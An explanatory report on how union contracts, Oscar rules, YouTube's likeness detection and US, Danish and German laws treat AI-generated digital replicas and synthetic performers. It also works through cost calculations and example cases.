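When eWeek published *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*, YouTube had shared too little about its likeness detection tool's accuracy, false positives and removals for outsiders to judge the tool. eWeek considered it more useful as an alert system than as a complete solution, partly because it had led to few removals. The low number is hard to interpret because YouTube might have rejected many requests, or most of the matches might have been harmless.

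YouTube later added voice to its likeness detection, in September 2026, to make matches more accurate, according to Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. On 4 December it began to introduce a separate tool that searches for imitations of an enrolled artist's singing voice. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) describes the tool as the first of its kind in the industry.

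To get this protection, performers give YouTube data about their faces, which they can't replace after a leak as they could a password. YouTube keeps the selfie video, legal name and template for up to three years after the person last signed in, and deletes them if the person leaves the scheme. Information from the photo ID stays in a separate payments profile until the user deletes it. Users can also tick an optional box to let YouTube use their templates to improve its detection models.

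Google, which owns YouTube, also sells video generators, so performers may reasonably ask how else it might use their data. YouTube says it will not train Google's generative models on that data without their consent. The search also scans the faces of people who never enrolled, including children, but YouTube says it discards their data immediately and cannot use it to identify them.

Dead performers and synthetic ones do not fit the standard enrolment process. Val Kilmer's family could supply old photographs but not a new selfie video, so his estate would need another way to search for unauthorised copies of him. Tilly Norwood has no government ID, so Particle6 would have to use another complaint procedure if somebody copied her face.

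## Union contracts and awards rules

Union contracts apply when a studio or advertiser openly wants to make a replica of a performer or put a generated character in a role, whereas face searches and generator filters mainly deal with copies the performer never approved. SAG-AFTRA negotiates separate contracts for film and television, commercials, video games and other work. Each sets minimum terms, and performers with enough bargaining power can ask for more.

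These contracts bind only the companies that sign them. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the major studios, and the Joint Policy Committee for advertisers and their agencies. The union also has some influence over other producers. SAG-AFTRA (2025) notes in its commercials agreement that its rules forbid members to license their replicas to a non-union production in any field that a union contract covers. A producer who wants to use a particular member's face therefore has to sign, while one who invents a face does not, because no member's permission is needed.

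### The 2023 film and television agreement

SAG-AFTRA won its first AI rules for film and television after a strike that stopped Hollywood production for nearly four months (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*). The union's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) set a term from 9 November 2023 to 30 June 2026.

The agreement treated replicas differently depending on where they came from. An "employment-based" replica was one a producer made with the performer's help while employing them, typically by scanning them. An "independently created" replica came from other material, such as old films, and appeared in a role the producer had not hired the performer to play. Val Kilmer's replica, made partly from his family's archive, is close to this second type.

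Producers needed consent to use either kind of replica in a new performance, but the pay rules differed. If an employment-based replica appeared in scenes the performer had not acted, the producer paid for the days it estimated the performer would have worked in person. For an independently created replica, the producer had to contribute to the union's benefit plans, but the fee was negotiable, which suited stars with good agents better than actors who badly needed the money.

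The agreement also had gaps that became more important as the software improved. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a producer could use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the performer, and could digitally alter a performance without fresh consent if the change stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The wording left unclear which version of the script counted. A producer who wanted a synthetic performer had to notify the union and bargain, but did not have to show any particular reason for using one.

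### Replicas under the 2026 agreement

SAG-AFTRA members approved a new agreement on 4 June 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that 91.42% of voters were in favour on a turnout of 19.25%. About 17.6% of eligible members therefore voted for it, and the result is weak evidence of the views of the roughly four fifths who did not vote.

The agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, a year longer than usual. That is a long time in this field, since video generators went from clips of about two seconds to single takes of 30 seconds in roughly four years.

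One of the new agreement's most useful changes for working actors covers replicas made without a scan. If a studio films an actor for a week and makes a replica from the footage, the replica still counts as employment-based, and the same rules on consent and pay apply as for a scanned replica.

The agreement also lets a producer rely on a script to alter a performance only if the performer received that script no later than the last day they performed the scene. If an actor films a scene in which her character refuses a bribe, and the producer later has the scene rewritten so that she takes it, the producer must ask for her consent before using a replica to change her performance to fit the rewrite.

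Producers must now pay a performer at least the rate for one day's acting for an independently created replica. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) list this rate as $1,283 until June 2027. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) lists a benefit-plan contribution of 22% from September, which brings the producer's minimum cost to $1,565.26. The performer also receives residuals, the payments for later showings, if an actor in the same role would have.

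The residuals may matter more than the fee. According to the Association of Talent Agents' wording of the rule, the minimum fee for using the replica is a day's pay, whether it has one line or the lead role. An actor with a large replicated role would have to negotiate for a suitable amount.

The consent requirement for dubbing takes effect later and covers only productions that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. A film that starts shooting in June 2027 is therefore exempt, even if its dubbed version comes out two years later. The original cast of *Watch the Skies* agreed to have their lip movements altered, but under the old rule a studio could have used replicas to dub its actors without asking them.

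A separate rule prevents studios from using replicas to break a strike. During a strike, a producer may not use a performer's replica for anything that requires consent if the performer could have refused to do the work in person. Without this rule, a studio might have used a striking actor's replica to finish a film. The rule does not cover synthetic performers, which have no performer behind them who could strike or withdraw consent.

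Several smaller terms deal with what happens to the data:

- Only people with a legitimate business need may have access to a replica, and the producer must make reasonable efforts to keep it secure.
- A producer who sells a replica remains responsible for the performer's rights unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing.
- A producer needs an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but does not automatically have to tell the performer what it is.

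The last of these is weak because a performer can hardly judge a reason without knowing it, and a newcomer may not want to start a job by asking.

### Training licences

The 2026 agreement does much less about the use of performances to train generators. A producer must notify the union only if it licenses performances for training to an unaffiliated company in return for payment and the resulting system is commercially available to the public. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence and any payment to performers.

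The rule gives the union a right to information and discussion in film, but no power to refuse. A studio would not have to give notice under this clause if it trained its own private generator on its film library or licensed the library to a sister company. Advertisers accepted a much stricter rule in 2025. They may not use work done under the commercials contract to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. This gives the union a remedy in commercials for its complaint about "stolen performances" that it lacks in film.

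### What counts as a "Synthetic"

The film agreement now uses the term "Synthetic" instead of "Synthetic Performer". The change fits the union's view that only a human being can be a performer. A generated character has to meet every part of the definition:

- **Generative AI created it.** A figure that artists built with conventional computer graphics does not count, even if it looks just as real.
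- **The producer hired no human performer for the role.** If an actor plays the scene and software gives them an invented face, the role has a performer.
- **It is meant to look like a human performer, and it does.** A cartoon fox fails the first half of this test. A generated man so badly made that nobody could take him for an actor would fail the second.
- **Nobody can recognise it as a particular performer.** A recognisable face brings in the rules for replicas.
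- **No human provides the voice.** One actor in a recording booth can take the character outside the definition.

The voice condition is the easiest to exploit. A producer could generate a character's face and body for a whole film and hire an actor for a few days to speak the lines. The producer would pay the voice actor but would not have to hire an on-camera actor or follow the special rules for synthetic performers.

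The definition of a synthetic performer depends heavily on facts about the production that viewers cannot see, such as whether the producer hired an actor for the role. Detectors and watermarks cannot show this either, so the union would need contracts, call sheets and editing records to tell a synthetic performer from an actor whose face was altered.

### The "significant additional value" test

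The studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes this part of the deal as a memorandum of understanding. The union can take a violation to arbitration, where an independent person decides the dispute, even though "do not intend" sounds like a statement of policy.

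A digital replica can count as human performance for this test, so the producer has to show what a synthetic performer adds over both a replica and an actor in person. If Duncan Crabtree-Ireland is right that synthetics and replicas can do almost the same things on screen, few synthetics should pass. The producer's remaining advantages would mostly be lower cost and not needing a performer's permission.

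The most important open question is whether lower cost counts as value. The agreement calls for value "to the motion picture", which suggests something an audience could notice. But a producer might argue that the money saved on a minor character paid for a better final scene. TheWrap reports that the union and the studios did not agree on a definition of value, so the first arbitrator to hear such a case may effectively have to write one.

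Before using a synthetic performer, the producer must notify the union and follow a fixed schedule for bargaining. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process, including any arbitration, to take about a month. That delay alone is a deterrent for a production that has already booked its crew and stages, but much less so for a film whose makers plan to generate most of it.

If the producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than what a human performer would have earned in the role. A penalty limited to that amount would often be worth risking. Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 and a generated character $5,000. With damages capped at the actor's pay, a producer who ignored the rule would save money on average unless the chance of losing the case was at least 90%. If an arbitrator could award $150,000, that threshold would fall to 30%. Legal costs would make breaking the rule even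 less attractive.

The terms that the Association of Talent Agents describes do not give the union a veto over synthetic performers. A rich studio that wanted a synthetic lead could use one and accept the risk of damages, but it would also have to negotiate its next contract with the same union.

### A stunt, a robot and a crowd

Suppose a script calls for a guard to fall from a burning tower, and no stunt performer could do it safely. Danger is a better reason than cost for using a synthetic performer, and Crabtree-Ireland says producers do cite it. But he says the union would ask why a replica of a member could not do the fall. For an unnamed guard seen for three seconds, the producer probably has no good answer, because a replica of a stunt performer could do the same fall and that person would be paid.

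If the film's star plays the character, the figure generated for the fall would be a replica, because the audience has to recognise the star.

A robot character might fall outside the rules. A metal machine with wheels does not give the impression of a human performer, so it is not a synthetic under the definition. An android that looks exactly like a woman does, so the producer would have to notify the union. The producer could then argue that the role is not human, or that a generated actor suits an artificial character. Crabtree-Ireland has acknowledged that producers might use the second argument. The argument is fairly good, but a replica with slightly wrong movements might be just as unsettling as a generated actor.

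The savings are most obvious for background crowds, which could cost a few dollars to generate. The union minimum for a background actor is $231 a day. If union terms covered all 200 people in a street scene, one day would cost $46,200 in wages and $9,933 in benefit contributions at 21.5%, a total of $56,133 before costumes and meals.

A production should fail the test, on any reading that excludes cost, if it would otherwise have hired those 200 people and is generating them only to save $56,000. The producer has a better argument if it would never have hired all 200. A low-budget film, for example, might have put 20 people in the street and left the rest empty, so no human would have played the other 180. The union would also have to discover that the crowd was generated, and blurred background figures are much easier to miss than a new face in a leading role.

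### Why the studios refused a "Tilly tax"

The union had proposed a simpler rule for film and television, nicknamed the "Tilly tax". A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund roughly what a member would have earned in the role. Crabtree-Ireland explained during the talks in March 2026, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans."

Two studio sources told TheWrap that the payment was unacceptable because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios generally resist contract terms for a technology before there is an established practice. This is somewhat reasonable, since a fee set in 2026 might look absurd by 2030. But the payment would have cost the studios nothing while they weren't using synthetic performers, so they presumably wanted to keep the option of using them cheaply.

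Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees an advantage in settling disputes on real projects as they arise, because this could lead to more concrete rules in the next contract. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty favours performers until then. He says a company that uses a synthetic is "taking a risk" because an arbitrator might disagree about the synthetic's value.

Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*, a digest of press coverage, mentions a group of actors in the union who would regard anything short of an outright ban as a failure. The undefined test gives them a reasonable complaint, because an actor who loses a part to a generated character cannot know in advance whether the producer has broken the contract. The uncertainty also deters cautious companies much more than reckless ones.

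A tax would not have solved the whole problem either. On a film like *As Deep as the Grave*, where most of the savings probably came from crew costs, a payment equal to one actor's wage would have made little difference. The tax would also have set a fixed price for synthetic performers, and a producer who paid it could have claimed the right to use as many as it liked. The value test is vaguer, but it requires producers to have a reason for using a synthetic performer.

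### The payment in commercials

Advertisers agreed in April 2025 to pay for using synthetic performers, three months before Tilly Norwood appeared on Instagram. Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*, summarise the terms for advertisers. If a synthetic performer appears in a commercial with at least one human principal on camera, the producer owes 1.5 times the session fee (the basic payment for working on one commercial), plus contributions to the pension and health plans.

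XR Extreme Reach's *2025 Rate Book* (2026) lists the on-camera session fee as $855.20. The rate applies to new commercials produced from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027, according to Marcus (2026), in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract & Audio Commercials Contract Rate Sheets*. For an advertisement in which a real actor talks to a generated neighbour, the producer would owe this much for the neighbour:

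| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1.5 × $855.20 | $1,282.80 |
| Contributions at 23.5% | $301.46 |
| Total before any amount for use | $1,584.26 |

Companies that authorise the Joint Policy Committee to bargain for them contribute at a lower rate, 19.95% according to XR Extreme Reach's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Rates*. Their total would be $1,538.72.

Actors in commercials often earn more from use fees, which depend on where and how long an advertisement runs, than from the session. The contract's wording leaves unclear whether the producer must pay the use fees a human would have earned or only the benefit contributions calculated on them.

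Use fees for thirteen weeks on streaming platforms are $3,000. The generated neighbour costs $5,289.26 if the producer owes the use fee and contributions on everything, or $2,289.26 if the producer owes only the contributions on the use fee. A replica of a real actor in the same part would cost $4,233.09, because the contract also sets 1.5 session fees for a replica's performance but lets the producer count one of them towards the use fee. These figures use the full contribution rate and leave out any holding fees, which advertisers pay to keep a commercial available.

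The synthetic neighbour therefore costs about $1,050 more than a replica under the first reading and about $1,950 less under the second. Advertisers have a financial reason to prefer a real person's likeness only under the first reading.

The money goes to the union's benefit plans, so the actor who might have played the neighbour receives no fee. It helps replace contributions the plans lose as jobs disappear, but an actor who no longer works enough to qualify for health cover may get nothing from it.

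The contract also forbids advertisers to use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". This test is clearer than the film agreement's because it bars advertisers from using one even when saving money is only an important part of the reason. But the penalty is weaker. An advertiser who breaks the rule must pay the benefit plans what a human would have earned, including use fees, so a company that expected to avoid detection even occasionally could save money by breaking it.

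The largest gap is in commercials with an entirely synthetic cast, for which the advertiser and the union must negotiate in good faith over the contribution, "if any". An advertiser that owes a definite sum for using one synthetic performer alongside one human might therefore negotiate the payment down to nothing if it removed the human too. The union could refuse, but a fixed minimum would have been safer.

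### Consent in commercials

Under the commercials contract, if a producer creates a synthetic performer by giving a generator an actor's name, photograph or recording, the producer needs that actor's consent and must pay at least one session fee. The rule applies even if the finished face does not resemble the actor, so it protects more than a recognisable likeness. It may be hard to enforce unless the producer keeps its prompts.

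For replicas, the producer has to give the performer a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. The contract's example is an advertisement for a light yogurt. An actor agrees that her replica may float through the air to represent the yogurt's lightness. The advertiser can later show the replica on a magic carpet without asking again, because that conveys the same idea. The advertiser needs new consent to show the replica meditating on a mountain, or to change its hair colour or accent.

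A performer's consent continues after death unless the performer limited it. An advertiser can still make a commercial the performer agreed to, within the agreed period, but it needs the estate's permission for a use the performer had not agreed to. If nobody can find a representative, the union can give consent. This is convenient for advertisers, though some performers may not want their union to make that decision for them.

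The producer must normally delete the replica when the right to use the commercial ends, and confirm this in writing within 90 days, unless the performer agrees to let the producer keep it. Deletion is a sensible precaution because companies that never signed the contract could use a leaked replica.

### Video games and British actors

Video-game performers spent almost eleven months on strike before ratifying their own agreement in July 2025. The agreement requires consent and disclosure for replicas, and lets performers suspend that consent for new material during a strike. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, calls the AI terms the notable change.

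One of the disputes was about old recordings. A bargaining document published by SAG-AFTRA (2025) in March shows that the union wanted the rules to cover every new replica, regardless of when the original performance took place, while the companies wanted them to cover only work recorded after the agreement took effect. This mattered a great deal to voice actors because a games company may have years of their recordings, which is ample material to clone their voices. The commercials contract covers new AI uses of old performances, in line with the union's position in this dispute.

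In Britain, members of the actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in December 2025 to refuse digital scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). The ballot was indicative, so it tested support for industrial action without starting any. Equity has used the threat of refusal to seek open terms and fair pay under an enforceable industry standard.

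Refusing scans would seriously hinder a production that needs an accurate 3D copy of an actor's body, but it would do less to stop a company from training a face or voice model on footage it already has. Equity therefore also needs a rule like the American one on replicas made without a scan.

### The Oscar rule

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, approved a rule on generated acting the day before the union and the studios announced their deal. For films released in 2026, the acting categories are open only to roles that are credited in the film's legal billing and "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", according to the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). Screenplays must have human authors, and the Academy can ask for more information about how a production used generative AI.

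An actor can still qualify under the rule if software changed their face. A performance like Tom Hanks's in *Here* should be eligible, since he acted the scenes and took part in the process. A role that software generated without an actor should not qualify, even if an estate approved it. The Kilmer film is due in 2027, so the following year's rules will probably apply to it, but if the wording stays the same, his replica would be very hard to enter for an acting award.

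The case is more difficult if a hidden actor supplied every movement and expression of a character with an invented face, because a human arguably performed the role. The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the producers, who might need the original footage to show how much of the actor's performance remains. They would also have to credit the actor for the role, which could undermine publicity that presents the star as artificial.

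The acting rule does not stop a film with a synthetic lead from competing for Best Picture or visual effects. It is likely to matter most to producers of prestigious dramas, who use acting nominations to attract stars and audiences. It gives companies that make commercials no such reason to hire human actors.

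## Laws against unauthorised replicas of real people

The law also applies to companies that have never signed a union contract. In the United States, performers rely mainly on state law, much of which developed from disputes over advertisements. Since 2024, several states have added rules for digital replicas.

### What a performer must prove

California's version of the right of publicity is influential because so many performers live and work there. A performer who sues under the state's judge-made law has to prove four things:

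- The defendant used the performer's identity.
- The defendant gained from the use, commercially or otherwise.
- The performer did not consent.
- The use caused harm.

A California statute gives living people a second way to sue, with minimum damages of $750, but it covers only knowing uses in advertising or on products. Harm is usually easy to show, since a lost licence fee counts, but identity is harder to establish.

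A performer can be recognisable even when their face is not shown. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974), a cigarette advertisement showed a racing driver's car with its number altered and his face not visible. A federal appeals court held that viewers might still identify him from the car's distinctive markings. The same court went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992), where an advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig and gown beside a game-show letter board. Although viewers would not have mistaken the robot for Vanna White, the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*, the setting made it obvious that it represented her, and the court let her claim proceed.

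Hiring a look-alike or sound-alike for an advertisement can also be unlawful. In 1984, Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis won a New York court order against a Christian Dior advertisement that used a look-alike. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Bette Midler's manager had refused to let her sing in a car commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her recording. The California statute protected only Midler's actual voice, but the appeals court ruled that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful under judge-made law. Tom Waits later won more than $2 million over a similar imitation in an advertisement for crisps.

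These decisions apply well to cases of voice cloning if the victim is famous. They help a working narrator much less, because listeners may have heard the voice hundreds of times without knowing whose it is.

Most of the newer statutes cover only a "highly realistic" replica that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. Samsung's robot would not meet that definition. But some of these statutes apply to films and songs, where the older law is weakest.

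### When free expression wins

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects films, songs and jokes about real people, even those made for profit. The Supreme Court has decided only one right-of-publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), in which a television news programme showed a human cannonball's entire 15-second act. The court held that the First Amendment did not give the station a right to broadcast the whole act without his consent, which gives producers little guidance on putting a known person's face into a new story.

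California courts usually ask whether a work transforms the likeness into something new. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the state's supreme court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, because the value of the shirts came mainly from the comedians' fame. Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the court protected a comic that turned two real musicians into half-human worms.

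Photorealism counts against a replica in court. The closest older case to today's digital replicas is *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011). The rock band had allowed a video game to show realistic avatars of its members playing its own songs, but players could also make the avatars perform other people's songs. A California appeals court let the band's claim proceed because the avatars were exact depictions of the musicians doing what had made them famous. A digital replica of an actor giving a new performance is much the same, because it also shows a performer doing what made them famous.

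*De Havilland v. FX* (2018) supports the opposite conclusion. Olivia de Havilland sued over a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her, and lost because film-makers do not need permission to portray real people. If the producers had generated de Havilland's own face instead, they could still have argued that they were telling a true story about her, but they would also have taken the likeness she used to earn her living. It is unclear which of the two decisions a court would follow in that situation.

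Other states use different tests. Missouri's supreme court asks whether the product mainly exploits the commercial value of a person's identity or mainly comments on that person. A national release may therefore have to satisfy several standards.

### California's rule on vague contracts

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a contract clause allowing a digital replica of a performer unenforceable if three conditions all hold: the replica would do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union contract that addresses replicas.

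For example, an actor without a lawyer or union might sign a contract for two days' work that lets the producer use her replica "in any manner". The producer cannot rely on that clause to generate scenes that would have required a third day of filming. The rest of the contract stands, so she keeps her pay.

The third condition substantially limits the law. If a lawyer had negotiated the clause for the same actor, and the actor had signed clearly stated commercial terms, the producer could enforce it however vaguely it described the uses. The law therefore protects performers who would otherwise sign away their replicas without help, but a performer whose lawyer gave bad advice could still be bound by the clause.

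### Dead performers in California and New York

California already protected celebrities for 70 years after their deaths, but largely exempted films and other expressive works. Since 2025, AB 1836 has extended that protection to digital replicas of dead celebrities in films and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without permission owes the rights holders $10,000 or their actual loss, whichever is higher. The law exempts news, satire, parody and fleeting uses. A documentary or biographical film may also use a replica to show the person as themselves, unless it gives the false impression that they took part.

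The $10,000 minimum would hardly deter a large studio, though an estate could claim much more if it proved what a licence would have cost.

Since 2021, New York has protected performers for 40 years after their death if they lived in the state when they died. A large loophole in its original rule let producers use a replica of a dead performer in a scripted film without permission if they included a conspicuous notice that the replica was unauthorised. The amendment of December 2025 instead requires prior consent from the heirs or executors. This is a sensible change, because a notice in the credits doesn't help a family that objects to the performance itself.

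Whether a performer's publicity rights survive death can depend on where the performer lived. In 2012, a federal appeals court held that Marilyn Monroe's successors had no publicity right because her legal home was New York when she died in 1962, and the state did not then recognise such rights after death. New York's later law does not cover Monroe because it applies only to people who died after it took effect.

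### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voice to the state's existing protection of name and likeness. It covers simulated voices as well as real recordings, so a singer does not need to prove that a clone contains any of the original recording. Protection lasts for ten years after death and then continues as long as somebody keeps using the right commercially.

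The act also applies to software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf. This helps artists who cannot afford a lawsuit, although the company's interests may differ from theirs.

### The federal NO FAKES Act

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would create a similar right nationwide. The May 2026 version is the bill's fourth in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's commentary *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

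Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill on 30 September by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can stop. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz objected, citing concerns about free speech. He had voted for the bill in committee. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

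The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every human being, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. People could not sell this right outright during their lifetime or lose it in bankruptcy. They could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Adults would have to sign it themselves, since the committee removed wording that let a representative do so. Licences for children would last at most five years and need a court's approval.

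These limits would not apply to a licence under a union contract that addresses replicas. A finished film that used a licensed replica could also stay in circulation after the licence expired, because otherwise no studio could safely release it.

The right would last for ten years after a person's death. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent public use of the voice or likeness. The committee made renewal easy for film stars' heirs by counting an old film still on sale as use. Val Kilmer's heirs would have the right until 2035 without renewing, and could keep it until 2095 if they renewed. Peter Cushing died in 1994, so his heirs would have to register soon after the act took effect, but could then keep the right until 2064.

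The bill would make it illegal to make an unauthorised replica available to the public, but not to generate one privately. It also covers products designed or marketed mainly to copy specifically identified people without permission. This would normally exclude a general video generator, but might include a small fine-tuning file published to reproduce one actor's face.

The bill explicitly exempts general-purpose tools, and an app that animates any photograph a user supplies would probably be exempt. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, overstates the bill's reach when it argues that the bill would outlaw building any tool capable of making an unauthorised likeness.

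A company would not be liable for a purely coincidental likeness to somebody who is unknown or whose likeness has no commercial value, such as a synthetic performer who happened to look like an unknown nurse in Ohio. Coincidence would be no defence if the performer looked like a famous actress, but the company would be liable only if it knew about the unauthorised likeness or had deliberately avoided knowing.

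A performer or their representative could notify a platform of an unauthorised replica, and the platform would have to remove it as soon as feasible to keep its legal protection. A site that hosts user uploads would also have to block later copies that match the file's digital fingerprint. The uploader could send a counter-notice with a notarised signature, and the platform could then restore the clip after at least 14 days, unless the performer sued.

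**Damages.** A successful plaintiff could claim actual losses plus the violator's profits, or the following amounts if they were higher:

| Who made the replica available | Statutory damages |
|---|---|
| A private individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work |
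| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

A label such as "made with AI" would not be a defence.

The bill exempts fleeting uses and replicas in genuine news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. Like AB 1836, it also exempts biographical portrayals that are not presented as authentic. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

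**Effect on state law.** The federal right would replace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except for claims that already existed on 2 January 2025. California's two new laws took effect one day before that cutoff, so AB 1836 would survive, as would the ELVIS Act. New York's amendment, which improved its 2021 rule, came almost a year after the cutoff, so the state might keep the original rule but lose the amendment.

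### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the NO FAKES Act argue that a single national right would protect people whom state law does not cover. Senator Chris Coons said that nobody should have to worry about their voice or likeness being stolen, "whether they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington" (*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office). SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures in favour, according to Roll Call, and YouTube and TikTok also support the bill. Mitch Glazier of the Recording Industry Association of America told IPWatchdog that the bill would reduce litigation (*NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers*, 2026).

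The bill's main opponents are civil-liberties groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, signed a letter against it in June 2026 with the American Civil Liberties Union and eight other groups. They argue that platforms would remove lawful clips to avoid penalties and that performers would sign away their new right.

The committee's text requires platforms to look only for copies of a particular work that somebody has already reported, and imposes no other duty to monitor uploads. Trendacosta (2026), writing for EFF in *Tell Congress*, describes a much broader duty, saying that platforms would have to filter for anything that might be a digital replica.

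A narrower version of the objection, that filters cannot judge context, is harder to answer. EFF (2025) raised it about the previous year's bill. For example, a journalist might post a fake clip unchanged, with a caption explaining why it is fake. The file would match the fingerprint of the removed clip, so the filter would block it even though the use was lawful.

The penalties also encourage platforms to remove clips. EFF warns that a platform that wrongly treats a clip as satire could owe $750,000, though that maximum applies only to platforms that have not tried in good faith to follow the rules, and only after 150 displays or copies of one work. Even a $25,000 penalty is enough to make a platform cautious. If a clip earns the platform $10 in advertising, leaving it up after a complaint makes financial sense only if the chance of losing a lawsuit over it is below one in 2,500.

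The bill limits a platform's liability to actual losses if the platform reasonably believed that a clip was not a digital replica, but not if it knew the clip was a replica and reasonably thought it was parody. Judging whether a clip is parody is harder and more likely to affect lawful speech, so extending the protection to those cases would answer much of EFF's criticism.

The sponsors reply that the 2026 version added counter-notices and penalties for false complaints. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a clip, or does not consider the exceptions in good faith before complaining, would owe at least $25,000. Trendacosta thinks this is too weak to deter a malicious complainant. The amount seems to match the harm of most single removals, but an uploader would have to pay for a lawsuit to collect it, and few people would do that over one removed joke.

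The Cato Institute points out that a platform may restore a clip after receiving a counter-notice, but does not have to. The uploader must use a notary, which adds cost and delay, while the complainant needs only an electronic signature. A complainant could also get a subpoena for an anonymous uploader's identity from a court clerk, without a judge first weighing the claim.

There are already signs that people would read the right broadly. According to Cato, Senator Peter Welch argued in committee that the bill was needed because of an AI-made attack advertisement on Becca Balint, a Vermont congresswoman and one of the bill's House sponsors. He said the advertisement "was not satire". Politicians who dislike a clip have an obvious reason to deny that it is satire, and phrases such as "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" would give them room to argue.

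EFF's letter gives the example of a background actor who signs a release on set and loses control of their face for years. The bill's ban on outright sale, ten-year limit and required description make this less likely than EFF suggests. It could still happen, because a detailed licence could be very broad, and the bill treats any person or company that acquires the right to authorise replicas as a right holder. Unlike AB 2602, the bill does not take into account whether the actor had a lawyer.

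### Denmark and Germany

In 2025, the Danish government proposed adding similar protection to its Copyright Act. The draft would let anyone object to a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice published without their consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. A separate rule would protect artists against imitations of their performances. Satire and parody would generally remain lawful.

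Copyright normally protects creative works rather than people's faces. The practical advantage of extending it to faces is that platforms already have procedures for copyright complaints. The draft act gave 31 March 2026 as its starting date, but producers need to check that date against the enacted version before relying on it.

Germany gets a similar result from older law. A 1907 statute generally requires a person's consent to publish their picture and, for ten years after their death, the consent of close relatives. Courts protect voices under a general right of personality. In August 2025, a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis in German, after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. The award reflected the cost of a licence. That compensates Lehmann fairly but is a weak deterrent, because getting caught using a voice without permission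 costs about the same as licensing it.

### Four cases

Val Kilmer's estate agreed to the use of his replica in the film *As Deep as the Grave*, which should prevent a publicity claim in California if the people who consented hold more than half of the right. Without that agreement, the producers could not have relied on the biographical exception, because the replica plays a priest, not Kilmer himself. The NO FAKES Act would lead to the same result, but would require a signed licence describing the uses. Under both laws, it is irrelevant whether Kilmer would have liked the performance.

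Suppose a user posts a realistic clip of Tom Cruise calling for a stunt double to climb a kitchen stool. The clip mocks his reputation for dangerous stunts and sells nothing, so the user should have a good defence under both current law and the federal bill. But under the bill, a complaint could keep the clip offline for two weeks or more, and by then few people might care about the joke. The user would have a weaker defence for a clip that simply showed Cruise in an exciting new fight, because it would use his likeness for its ordinary entertainment value.

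In 2023, Tom Hanks warned the public about an advertisement for a dental plan that used an AI version of him without his permission. This is the easiest of the four cases to win, since the advertiser used a famous face to sell something. Hanks could also sue for false endorsement under federal trademark law. The main difficulty may be finding the advertiser, which makes the platform's liability important.

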